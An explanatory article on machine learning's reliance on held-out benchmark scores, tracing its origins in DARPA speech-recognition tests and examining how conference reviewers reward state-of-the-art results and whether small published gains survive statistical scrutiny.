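# How machine learning's reward for better test scores shapes its research, compared with the physical sciences

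## What is held-out performance, and how did it become machine learning's standard?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers who propose a new learning method usually have to show that it predicts better than earlier methods on data not used to train it. Physicists, chemists and astronomers value prediction too, but their journals also publish measurements, explanations, searches that found nothing, and theories that do not yet predict any better than the old ones. Critics of machine learning argue that its narrower standard excludes methods that would have to perform worse at first in order to perform better later. How right they are depends partly on the standard's purpose. It took hold from the 1980s on, largely because funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research could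 not tell whether any of it worked.

### How a score comes about

To build a program that reads handwritten digits, researchers collect many thousands of images, and people label each one with the digit it shows. The researchers then split the collection into *training data* and *test data*. The program learns from the images and labels in the training data. The researchers hold back the test data until the program has finished learning, and it must then predict their labels from the images alone. *Held-out performance* is how well it predicts those labels.

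The separation matters because a program can score perfectly on its training data by memorising them. The results below are invented, but the two sets are the same sizes as those in MNIST, a famous collection of digits.

| Method | Error on 60,000 training images | Mistakes on 10,000 test images | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.0% | 9,000 | 90.0% |
| Linear classifier (baseline) | 7.0% | 760 | 7.6% |
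| Best earlier method | 0.9% | 140 | 1.4% |
| **New method** | 0.2% | **110** | **1.1%** |

The lookup table stores every training image with its label and guesses whenever an image is new, which means it gets nine in ten new images wrong, since there are ten digits. The linear classifier, which adds up the pixels with different weights, is a *baseline*, an existing method for the new one to beat. The third row shows the best previously reported score, the *state of the art* or SOTA. The new method makes 30 fewer mistakes in 10,000, so it becomes the state of the art and its inventors print its score in bold, though the table doesn't show why it does better.

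The *metric* is the rule that turns predictions into a number, here the share of wrong answers. A *benchmark* fixes the task, the data and the metric so that different groups can compare their methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts a fourth component, a public *leaderboard* that ranks models by their scores, as MNIST's still does.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the test set has n images, and the model f gives the label f(xᵢ) to the image xᵢ, whose true label is yᵢ. Then

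held-out error = (number of images with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

What a researcher really wants is the true error, the rate of mistakes on fresh images from the same source. If the test images are a random sample from that source, and nobody used them in building f, a standard result in probability theory (Hoeffding's inequality) limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

P(|held-out error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

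With 10,000 test images, the chance of a gap larger than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. The bound depends only on the size of the test set and the margin ε, so it is the same for a lookup table, a linear rule, or a billion-parameter network whose workings nobody understands.

Researchers publish such results mostly at three annual conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, the youngest of the three, in 2013 for deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers. Computer scientists generally treat the full paper in the conference proceedings as the final publication, whereas in most of physics a conference talk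 is a preliminary report and the journal article is what counts. Conferences have fixed deadlines, and their reviewers decide within a few months. This speed matters in machine learning because a record may last only until the next deadline.

Universities and company laboratories also look for papers at these conferences when they hire, so a new graduate without any starts at a disadvantage. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thought the field could evaluate its models much better if people did not "lazily maximize the number of publications".

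### Decades without a score

For most of AI's first thirty years, researchers had no such tables. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the period from archives and 45 interviews. The founders, who met for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, wanted to build machines that think but could not agree on what that meant. John McCarthy favoured formal logic. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together, while Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated the way people solve problems. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks modelled loosely on nerve cells. Each camp demonstrated its programs on toy problems, such as small puzzles or a simulated table of blocks, and methods that succeeded on these rarely worked on larger problems. No two camps were attempting the same task, so there was little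 point in asking whose program was better.

The money came with few conditions. The main American funder was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. J. C. R. Licklider, who set up its computing programme, believed in funding people rather than projects. DARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 2.2 million dollars in 1963, and for decades afterwards it gave grants of two or three million a year to a few elite universities. Many of the officials who managed these grants could not follow the technical work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, quoted by Koch and Peterson, they judged it at meetings by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

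Peer review did not make up for this. Kenneth Church, a graduate student at MIT in the late 1970s, recalls in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) that evaluation "was not a thing" then. Reviewers for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for language processing, gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the others. Most sciences use slow, many-sided judgement by peers, which Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation, but in AI it had produced almost no agreement.

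The neighboring field of information retrieval, the search for relevant documents in a library, was an exception. Its researchers had been sharing test collections since the 1960s. They scored each system by how many of the documents it returned were relevant and how many of the relevant ones it found. Church and Hestness recall that a paper with good numbers got good reviews in that field whichever school it came from. The idea of a shared test was therefore already old when DARPA took it up, and DARPA added the power to make other people use it.

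### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". The letter was ruder than the pessimistic report on machine translation he had written for the National Academy of Sciences in 1966. Pierce compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and wrote that people who sell such schemes rely on deceit and glamour.

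Besides its insults, Pierce's letter made two arguments, which Sadaoki Furui (2015) sets out in a Japanese retrospective with the same title. The first was that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and Pierce saw no prospect of that. Listeners catch only a small part of what another person says and fill in the rest from memory and expectation. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreign speaker cannot. Phones can now transcribe ordinary speech, so Pierce was wrong about the prospects, though perhaps not about how much knowledge of language the task requires.

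Pierce's other argument, which was harder to answer, was about method. He complained that researchers had spent a great deal of time and money without gaining any basic, clear and certain knowledge. In Furui's summary, their work was experience and not experiment. A team would build a system, watch it work on some words and fail on others, and move on, and nobody else could learn much from it.

Accounts differ on how long the letter's effects lasted. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research, and Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it some years later. DARPA funded another round of work on rule-based systems between 1972 and 1975. Koch and Peterson hold that, apart from this, Pierce largely stopped American funding for the field until 1986. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to the DARPA manager Charles Wayne, Church (2017) also attributes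 a funding winter to Pierce's criticisms.

### The DARPA tests

By the mid-1980s AI as a whole was heading for trouble. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from thousands of hand-written if-then rules, but the systems were brittle and the boom collapsed. Speech recognition was risky to fund in that climate. According to Koch and Peterson, Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, found a way out in 1985 by proposing a competition. Teams would build systems to transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the team with the most words right would win the grant, and everybody would have to share their methods. This arrangement later became known as the *common task framework*.

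Koch and Peterson describe the first competition, which Charles Wayne organised in 1987, soon after he moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system. BBN, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. It estimates those probabilities from recordings. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's model, says that theory-minded linguists used to dismiss such models as "dumb engineering". To everyone's surprise, the statistical system came out slightly ahead. A year later, with five more teams competing, it won decisively.

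Documents from the time support some of this account but complicate the rest. David Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards, planned the tests and analysed the results. His notes show that the first round was barely a common test. BBN tested a speaker-dependent system, which had trained on the voices of the people it was tested on, using 25 recorded sentences from each of four people. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a system that had to recognise speakers it had not trained on, using different recordings, ten sentences from each of ten people. These details come from Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988). Each laboratory could also choose its own grammar and scoring software, according to his *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987).

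Three people did read 30 sentences aloud at each laboratory, which comes closer to a common test. But BBN's system first adapted to each voice on ten extra sentences, and Carnegie Mellon's did not, so a slight lead for BBN could not have shown whether statistics or rules worked better.

The comparison became fair in stages, and the participants first had to agree on many details of scoring. To score a transcript, software lines it up with the correct text and counts the words that the system replaced, left out or added. A system that gets one word wrong in an eight-word sentence and adds another makes two errors in eight words, an error rate of 25 per cent. Without agreed conventions, the software would have counted some correct answers as mistakes. For example, Carnegie Mellon's system might print "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's printed "San Diego" as two words where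 the official list had one.

By October 1987 Pallett's bureau had written standard scoring software, and 100 of the test sentences were the same for both kinds of system. In June 1988 every system was tested on the same set for the first time. It had 300 sentences from twelve speakers, chosen so that people could compare results "on identical test material". Pallett's rules forbade tuning a system on the test sentences, but they allowed so many exceptions that he thought repeated use would amount to training on the test.

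The records also differ from Koch and Peterson's account on who was involved. Lee Baumann, who organised the March 1987 workshop, wrote in the foreword to its proceedings, DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), that Commander Sears managed the speech programme, and he did not mention Wayne. NIST, as the bureau had become by 1989, listed four participants in the early tests (BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI), whereas Koch and Peterson's account implies seven by 1988. Their five extra teams may belong to a later round. The two camps had also become less distinct. In April 1988 Carnegie Mellon was reporting results for a new system, Sphinx, which itself used hidden Markov models.

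Koch and Peterson interviewed people more than thirty years after the event, and people tend to remember events as a simple contest between two people. Pallett's notes are better evidence for the dates, the teams and the test material, but the witnesses agree with Koch and Peterson on the larger point. Pallett cites a DARPA planning draft on performance evaluation from December 1985, which fits the date of Sears's proposal. Church credits Wayne with reviving funding by emphasising evaluation, and adds that no other sort of programme could have found money at the time, at least in America. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, wrote in an abstract for the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that DARPA had run most of its speech and language research through common tasks since 1987. He said the practice began as an attempt to insure against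 fraud. Sears probably deserves the credit for the first tests, and Wayne for making them last.

### From speech to the whole field

Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at the ACL's conferences were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were a decade later. Evaluation sections in language processing papers went from unusual to nearly universal over roughly the same period.

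Machine learning proper, which held its first workshop in 1981, had no single patron to impose a test, but it also came to judge methods on held-out data, as Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht recount in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). By the late 1980s, people in the field saw that they needed better benchmarks, and David Aha, a graduate student, put several datasets on a server at the University of California, Irvine, for anyone to download. This collection became the UCI repository. Researchers split a dataset into training and test parts, trained their methods on the first and ranked them by their performance on the second.

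In DARPA's speech tests, the bureau chose unused recordings for each round and sent them out shortly before the deadline. Someone who downloads a UCI dataset has both the training and test data from the start. No outside body withholds the test data, so the method relies on trust. Hardt and Recht write that the split "elicits the promise" that the learning algorithm will use only the training data.

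The habit spread through competitions and public datasets. Bell Labs released MNIST in 1993, conferences began to host contests, and companies eventually replaced the government as sponsors. Some parts of the field adopted the habit later. Church and Hestness remember NeurIPS as a mostly theoretical conference until not long before they wrote.

The 2012 ImageNet competition fixed the standard in most people's minds. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, about 1.3 million at the time, and from 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly competition in recognising what the photographs show. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989. It was new mainly in its size, 60 million adjustable parameters, and in its use of graphics chips, which made it possible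 to train.

Neural networks had been out of fashion for years. Andrew Gordon Wilson, another of the researchers in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, speaks of "a lot of stigma" around them, and thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept them, or might still not have done so. Nobody can check this, and Koch and Peterson point out that neural networks were making similar gains on other image collections and in language processing. Still, in the 90,000 papers from fourteen AI venues that Koch and Peterson analysed, covering 1993 to 2018, work on neural networks rises sharply in 2013. Church and Liberman report colleagues' view that the field had been slow to appreciate these networks because it had no way of validating whether they were a good idea.

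### The case for the standard

Church and Hestness describe the old disputes in linguistics as "content-free debates" in which personalities mattered more than facts. With a common test, researchers could instead compare which system got more words right, and accept the answer even if they agreed on nothing else. This did not settle which theory of language was true. The hidden Markov model is the clearest case, since it kept outscoring other systems even though many experts thought it intellectually worthless.

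The test ended a bad habit that Church describes from the boom years, when researchers would promise something ambitious, declare it solved at the end of the grant, and then ask funders for money to do something even more ambitious. In 1988, when he was about to present a program that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him that this problem was already solved, and so was all of syntax. He was frightened to present such a modest subject at a conference, but the audience was pleased to see something that worked and could pass a credible evaluation. After that, a DARPA manager who knew no linguistics could see whether the error rate had fallen since the previous year.

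Liberman thought the most important effects might instead be lower barriers to entry and faster communication between scientists. An outsider with a good score doesn't need a famous supervisor or a shared philosophy. But one of his colleagues complained that the discipline was like being back in first grade.

The best-known defence of the system is *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), in which the Stanford statistician David Donoho built on Liberman's account. He reduced the common task framework to a public training set, competitors who try to infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each submitted rule on test data the competitors cannot see. He called the framework the "secret sauce" of machine learning and argued that it explained the field's successes better than any particular algorithm did. He thought academic statisticians had cleverer theory but lacked this framework.

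Donoho also passed on some of Liberman's lessons from the DARPA years. Error rates on a common task tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data, and most of the progress comes from many small improvements. If errors fall by a tenth each year, they halve in under seven years without a breakthrough. Donoho's later essay, *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), added shared code to shared data and open challenges. With all three in place, an outsider can download the current best method, rerun it, change one thing and see at once whether the score improves. This is a strong argument for rewarding small gains, but it also describes a process in which every step must improve the score, which leaves no obvious place for a method that starts out worse.

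Hardt's defence starts from the mathematics. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he describes a rule under which anything goes on the training data, so long as the test data decide the ranking. A researcher may borrow from physics, copy a rival or tinker at random without justifying any of it. Hoeffding's inequality makes this safe because its guarantee does not depend on where the model came from. The guarantee also covers many competitors at once. For k models tested on n examples, the chance that even one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2nε²). If a thousand teams each submit one model to a test set of 100,000 images, the size of ImageNet's in 2012, the chance that any score is wrong by more than one percentage point is at most about four in a million. An error of one point would be small compared with AlexNet's winning margin that year, which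 was more than ten points.

The calculation assumes that all the teams fixed their models before seeing any scores. In practice, teams look at the leaderboard, adjust their models and submit again, often for years on the same data, so the formula no longer applies. For this reason, Hardt puts less weight on the scores themselves than on the order in which a benchmark ranks the models.

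## How much do machine learning venues reward a better score?

None of the leading machine learning conferences requires a new method to beat the state of the art, and some tell reviewers not to insist on it. Researchers still complain that a method without a winning score is very hard to publish. Reviewers probably do prefer higher scores, but it is unclear how strongly, because studies of reviewing measure the preference only indirectly and many losing results probably never reach a reviewer.

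### The written rules

The NeurIPS organisers expect most authors to choose the general contribution type when they submit a paper. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to judge these papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. A better score matters mainly for significance, where reviewers consider whether the paper tackles a difficult task "in a better way than previous work". They also consider whether other people will build on the ideas, whether the paper advances understanding, and whether it offers unique data or unique conclusions about existing data. Originality does not require a new method, because NeurIPS considers insight from evaluating existing methods equally valuable.

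Theory papers don't have to beat anything. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a theorist who designs a new algorithm need not outperform the best applied methods, and that they should not penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments. They judge it on whether the proofs are correct and the assumptions appropriate. Someone who proves something interesting about an inaccurate algorithm can therefore publish without comparing it with anything. Someone who has the same algorithm, no theorem, and good reasons to think it will improve cannot use this exemption, and that is the person the critics worry about. (NeurIPS now has separate types for negative results and for highly novel ideas, both with a high bar.)

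ICML (2026) asks reviewers to rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall mark from 1 to 6. None of the four ratings is for beating a baseline, and ICML asks reviewers to consider whether modest improvements could open new directions. Experiments matter more in the overall mark, where "weak evaluation" is one example of a reason to reject a paper and the highest mark requires strong evaluation. A weak evaluation is not the same as a poor result, since a careful experiment can show that a method loses. But a reviewer disappointed by a losing method could easily write "weak evaluation" on the form.

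ICLR tells reviewers in its guide that significance "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results", provided the paper convincingly demonstrates new and relevant knowledge.

The language processing community has gone furthest in discouraging reviewers from demanding record scores. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for most of the ACL's major conferences, gives reviewers a list of objections they should think twice about. One is that the results do not surpass the state of the art. ACL Rolling Review calls state-of-the-art results "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". A paper might instead make a system cheaper to run or easier to interpret, and it doesn't need a record if it never claimed one. Another objection on the list is that the results are negative, because the community needs to know when something fails that people could have expected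 to work. Authors can report a reviewer who relies on these objections, and the area chair, who supervises the reviewers and recommends a decision, takes the report into account.

ACL's *Reviewing Advice* (2021) advises against giving low scores to any system that falls short of the state of the art, which the conference organisers said some reviewers had done at earlier conferences. The organisers were in a good position to know, but this is testimony, and they did not say how many reviewers had done it.

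### What the most cited papers emphasise

The papers themselves are better evidence of what the field values. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They coded more than 3,500 sentences for the qualities presented as desirable, starting with a list of ethical principles and user rights and adding other values as they found them. Performance came up in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77.

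Birhane and colleagues found that papers usually report good scores on several datasets or tasks as evidence that a method generalises, so rewarding generalisation partly means rewarding performance.

The ranking of the values is more reliable than the exact percentages. Forty of the papers were coded by two readers, who agreed 87 per cent of the time. Because most values are absent from most papers, two readers would often agree even if they were partly guessing. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.45, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Birhane and colleagues call this moderate. The readers agreed more closely on which values were the most common.

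A paper counts towards the 96 per cent if even one sentence in it treats performance as desirable. Birhane and colleagues print ten of these sentences, picked at random. In six, the writers claim that their own method matches or beats others. The other four include a remark that a well-known technique performs impressively but takes too much computing, and a theorem about accuracy. The share of papers that claim to beat other methods is therefore probably lower than 96 per cent, though Birhane and colleagues describe a measured improvement over past work as the most common way for researchers to present their contribution.

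The sample also limits what anyone can conclude about reviewers. Every paper in it had been accepted and then become famous, so there are no rejected papers for comparison. Winning methods may collect citations because later researchers have to use them as baselines, which would raise the share even if reviewers were indifferent to scores. The newest papers are from 2019. Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers because they wanted to study the work that shapes the field. They also point out that authors write to win reviewers' approval, so a paper's text shows what its authors think reviewers want. If so, the study is strong evidence about what authors believe but weaker evidence about what reviewers do.

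### Do reviewers turn down methods that lose?

A direct test would send reviewers two versions of the same paper, identical except that the method narrowly beats competing methods in one and narrowly loses to them in the other. The closest studies used ordinary reviews and decisions, where papers with winning methods may differ from those with losing methods in many other ways.

Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, trained simple programs to predict whether each of 427 papers submitted to ICLR in 2017 was accepted. The best program was right 65.3 per cent of the time, while always guessing "reject" would have been right 57.6 per cent of the time. The program used several features of each paper, including whether the abstract contained the term "state-of-the-art". Removing that feature lowered its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

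This is the closest thing to a test of whether claiming a record predicts acceptance, but it's a weak one. The fall in accuracy means the term carried some information, but it doesn't show whether the term helped or hurt a paper. Kang and colleagues also held out only about a twentieth of the papers for testing, so the 3.5-point fall amounts to roughly one paper.

Reviewers for the ACL's 2017 conference marked several aspects of each paper separately. In 275 of their reviews, the overall recommendation correlated most strongly with the mark for substance (0.59), which measured how much work the paper contained, whatever its quality. Clarity came next (0.42). The correlation was only 0.15 for meaningful comparison with other work and almost zero for soundness. However, reviewers gave no mark for whether the method scored better than others, and the reviews came only from people who had agreed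 to release them.

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) later predicted decisions from far more papers, training models on 25,000 ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected, with authors' names removed. The best model used images of the pages and got 68 per cent of the decisions right, where guessing would get 50. Models given only the text did worse, even though it included the tables of results. A much simpler predictor, based mostly on a paper's length and its numbers of references and figures, reached 61.1 per cent. Those features may reflect the amount of work behind a paper, which would fit Kang and colleagues' result for substance. The larger models could still be using winning numbers in the tables, since nobody can tell exactly what they rely on.

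Konan and colleagues roughly estimate that no predictor could do much better than about 80 per cent on such a set, because the decisions are partly luck. They based the estimate on an experiment at NeurIPS 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two independent committees reviewed the same tenth of that year's submissions and disagreed on 23 per cent of them. If each committee accepted about 26 papers in every 100 and they disagreed on 23, the second committee rejected 11 or 12 of the first's 26, which is nearly half. A good score may therefore improve a paper's chances, but it cannot guarantee acceptance.

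Anyone who uses ICLR's public review scores to measure the reward for a better test score also has to separate that reward from the effect of the paper's topic. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that papers with the same average reviewer score had different chances of acceptance in different topics. Among 2026 papers with an average near 5, the typical gap between two topics was about six percentage points. If records are easier to set in a new topic with few competitors, anyone who compares papers without accounting for topic could mistake the effect of a topic's popularity for a reward for setting a record.

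*LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what the ACL calls *lazy thinking*, which is dismissing a paper by a rule of thumb, without a thorough analysis. The researchers used a language model to pull suspect passages out of 684 reviews from 2022, and experienced reviewers classified 500 of these passages by hand. Unjustified requests for extra experiments were the most common type, followed by complaints about novelty and about the paper's English. Complaints that a method fell short of the state of the art were not among the top three.

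That is some evidence against the idea that reviewers automatically reject losing methods. But the classifiers agreed with each other only moderately, and the ACL had been telling reviewers since 2021 not to make this complaint. A reviewer who wants a losing paper rejected can ask for more experiments instead. The complaint may also be rare because most authors submit only methods that win.

The ACL let authors flag faulty reviews at its 2023 conference. They complained most often about a group of reviewers' shortcuts that included "too simple" and "not SOTA" (not state of the art), according to ACL (2023). Purkayastha and colleagues put the group at 24.3 per cent of all reported problems. The figure covers several shortcuts, so it doesn't show how many complaints were about reviewers faulting a paper for not beating the best score. Authors complained most about reviews with low marks, so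 some of the flags may reflect disappointment more than bad reviewing.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the same conference. Papers about efficiency, or about languages and settings with little data, did at least as well as ordinary papers that aimed at better performance, and most of the less common kinds of contribution had higher acceptance rates than standard engineering work. However, the organisers had made an effort to match papers with reviewers interested in that kind of contribution, which larger conferences may not manage. These papers also offered something other than a record score. A method that is less accurate than its rivals, and not yet more efficient or simpler, has a weaker case for acceptance.

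*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) contains a checklist of reviewers' behaviour. One item is whether the results clearly improve on state-of-the-art baselines, and another describes a perceived lack of novelty as one of the most common reasons for rejection. The checklist doesn't weight its items, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Reviewers seem to look for an improvement on the state of the art, alongside novelty and a good quantity of experiments, and the lack of an improvement probably counts against a paper without always leading to rejection.

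### Why a number suits a hurried reviewer

Suppose a reviewer has two papers about recognising handwritten digits. One presents a new method with an error rate of 1.1 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the best earlier method. The other explains why neural networks confuse fours with nines, and uses that explanation to build a method with an error rate of 1.6 per cent.

The reviewer can check the first group's main claim in a minute by seeing which of two numbers in a table is smaller. To check the second group's claim, the reviewer has to know what people already understood about fours and nines, decide whether the experiments support the explanation, and think of other explanations the group missed. That could take a day, and a reviewer from a neighbouring specialism might not be able to do it at all.

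The reviewer then has to turn a judgement into a mark, and an area chair has to compare it with marks for papers on quite different subjects. Insights about digit recognition and translation have no common scale, and neither do error rates on the two tasks. But "beats the best earlier method" means the same for both, so the area chair can use it to compare papers that otherwise have little in common.

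Finally, criticism based on a score is easier for a reviewer to defend when the authors reply. Authors can dispute a reviewer's opinion that their explanation is uninteresting, but if the reviewer writes that their method is 0.2 points worse than the baseline, they can only argue that the comparison is irrelevant, because the number is in their own table. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers who call a method unoriginal to name the earlier work, while a reviewer who calls it worse than the baseline already has the evidence. Scores also protect authors, since a reviewer who dislikes a method that beats the baseline has to find some other reason to reject it.

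All of this matters more when reviewers are short of time. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290, just under a quarter. If each paper had four reviews, each of the 20,518 reviewers would have had about four papers, which is manageable for someone who has the time and knows the subject. But the organisers write that recruiting on this scale makes inexperienced reviewers more likely, and that some new topics may not yet have enough qualified reviewers.

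The load is much heavier in more senior roles. The 1,663 area chairs had 13 papers each on average, and the 199 senior area chairs who supervised them had 108. Zhong (2026) calculates in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that the senior figure was about 80 the year before. Nobody can read 108 papers properly alongside another job. Zhong argues that people in this position fall back on numerical ratings and other quick signals, and that reviewers whom conferences force to serve write stock complaints such as "needs more experiments".

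Submissions elsewhere have grown as fast or faster. Xu and colleagues count 2,978 submissions to ICLR in 2021 and 18,790 in 2026, leaving out papers that never went through full review. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 in May 2026 and describes this as a reviewing crisis. Of those papers, 38 per cent came from authors with no available publication record. Conferences now draft many of their reviewers from authors who have published before, so newcomers' papers add reviewing work but few reviewers.

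It is plausible that overload makes reviewers rely more on scores, but this still lacks a direct test. Purkayastha and colleagues attribute lazy reviewing to people's tendency to rely on simple rules under time pressure, which psychologists have long known about. They also found that most of the dismissive passages were one sentence long. But they did not compare hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, and neither did Zhong, whose paper argues for reform.

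### The results that nobody submits

In *Show What You Know*, Hermansky and Morgan (2003) observed that the hypothesis in a typical collection of speech recognition conference papers is almost always that the system's performance improves. When an experiment fails to support that hypothesis, hardly anyone publishes the result. Hermansky and Morgan suspected that self-censorship by authors was "at least a major cause" of this. As reviewers and editors in the field, they had rarely seen a negative result submitted, except with a positive one added to get the paper accepted.

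Two people in one specialism said this more than twenty years ago, and they offered it as a suspicion, though their reasoning is easy to follow. Better evidence is hard to get because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write.

An author whose method has lost must first work out why. The idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, the settings may be poor, or the difference may be due to chance. Hermansky and Morgan concede that a failure can have many causes and does not by itself confirm any hypothesis. They also accept that random mistakes are more likely to make a system worse than better, which gives reviewers a good reason to be more sceptical of a loss than of a win. To persuade reviewers that the method itself is at fault, the author has to rule out the other causes, which can take more experiments than a winning paper would need. Authors who expect worse odds of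 publication even after this work will often do better to start another project, especially if they are students who need publications to get a job.

Even a mild preference among reviewers can have a large effect once authors anticipate it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Methods that win | Methods that lose |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that researchers finish | 500 | 500 |
| Papers that authors submit | 500 | 50 |
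| Papers that reviewers accept | 150 | 10 |

The reviewers in this example accept 30 per cent of the winning papers and still accept 20 per cent of the losing ones. If every author had submitted, they would have accepted 100 losing papers, which would have made up 40 per cent of the conference. Because nine in ten of the losing authors do not submit, losing papers make up only about 6 per cent.

A researcher who studied only the reviewers' decisions would find the modest gap between 30 and 20 per cent and miss most of what had happened. That gap could also understate reviewers' preference for winning results, because authors are most likely to submit a losing result when the rest of the paper is unusually good. The losing papers that reviewers see may therefore be better in other respects than the winning ones, so reviewers who accepted both kinds equally often could still be holding the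 losing papers to a higher standard.

Reviewers' and authors' habits then reinforce each other. ACL Rolling Review warns its reviewers that they tend to judge a paper against a typical paper from their own specialism, and may mark it down for being a different sort of work. Reviewers who almost never see a method that loses to existing ones will find such a paper strange, and authors who expect that reaction will not submit theirs. A conference can quickly change its instructions to reviewers, but authors will submit different papers only if they believe reviewers will follow those instructions.

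## Do the published improvements hold up?

Large published improvements usually hold up when researchers re-test them on new data. Many small ones are no bigger than chance would produce, and some disappear when researchers tune the older methods as carefully as the new one. Rewarding better test scores has therefore improved predictions more reliably over a decade than in any single paper.

### How much of a gain could be luck?

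Suppose an existing method labels 94 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly and a new one labels 94.3 per cent correctly, a lead of 30 images. If somebody drew another 10,000 images from the same source, both scores would change a little, because some samples happen to contain more hard images than others. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that change. For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, it is

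standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.94 × 0.06/10,000) ≈ 0.0024

or 0.24 percentage points. About 95 per cent of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a measured 94 per cent fits any true accuracy from about 93.5 to 94.5. The new method's score lies inside that range.

The difference between two scores is noisier than either score alone. If each method had its own random test set, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.33 points, and two equally good methods would differ by 0.3 points or more in over a third of comparisons. The same 30-image lead is better evidence when both methods make fewer mistakes. If the error rates were 1.4 and 1.1 per cent, the lead would be nearly two standard errors of the difference, compared with less than one here.

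Researchers can do better by comparing the two methods image by image. Most images are easy for both methods or hard for both, so only the images that one method gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose there are 130 of these, and the new method gets 80 right and the old one 50. If the methods were equally good, each of these images would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in a hundred times. If there were instead 600 such images, split 315 to 285, the new method would still lead by 30, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five. A reader who sees only scores of 94.0 and 94.3 in a table cannot tell which case applies.

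Papers rarely report what a reader needs to judge whether an improvement is real. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten examined ten highly cited papers from the 2016 to 2020 meetings of CVPR, the main computer vision conference. None gave any measure of uncertainty or tested whether the gain could be due to chance. The sample is small, comes from one specialism and was judged by one person, but it suggests that leaving out these checks was normal.

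Even a convincing image-by-image comparison only shows that one trained model beats another, while papers usually claim that one *method* beats another. Training a neural network starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a random order, so the same code produces a slightly different model each time. To compare methods, researchers have to train each of them several times. If one method's runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, someone who trains it five times and reports the best run will, on average, report a score 0.23 points above the method's mean. Reporting the best run could therefore produce most of a 0.3-point gain without any improvement in the method.

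Runs vary more in some projects than in others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. The differences between runs were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. Yet the model reasoned in Greek every time, at similar length, so chance affected some results far more than others.

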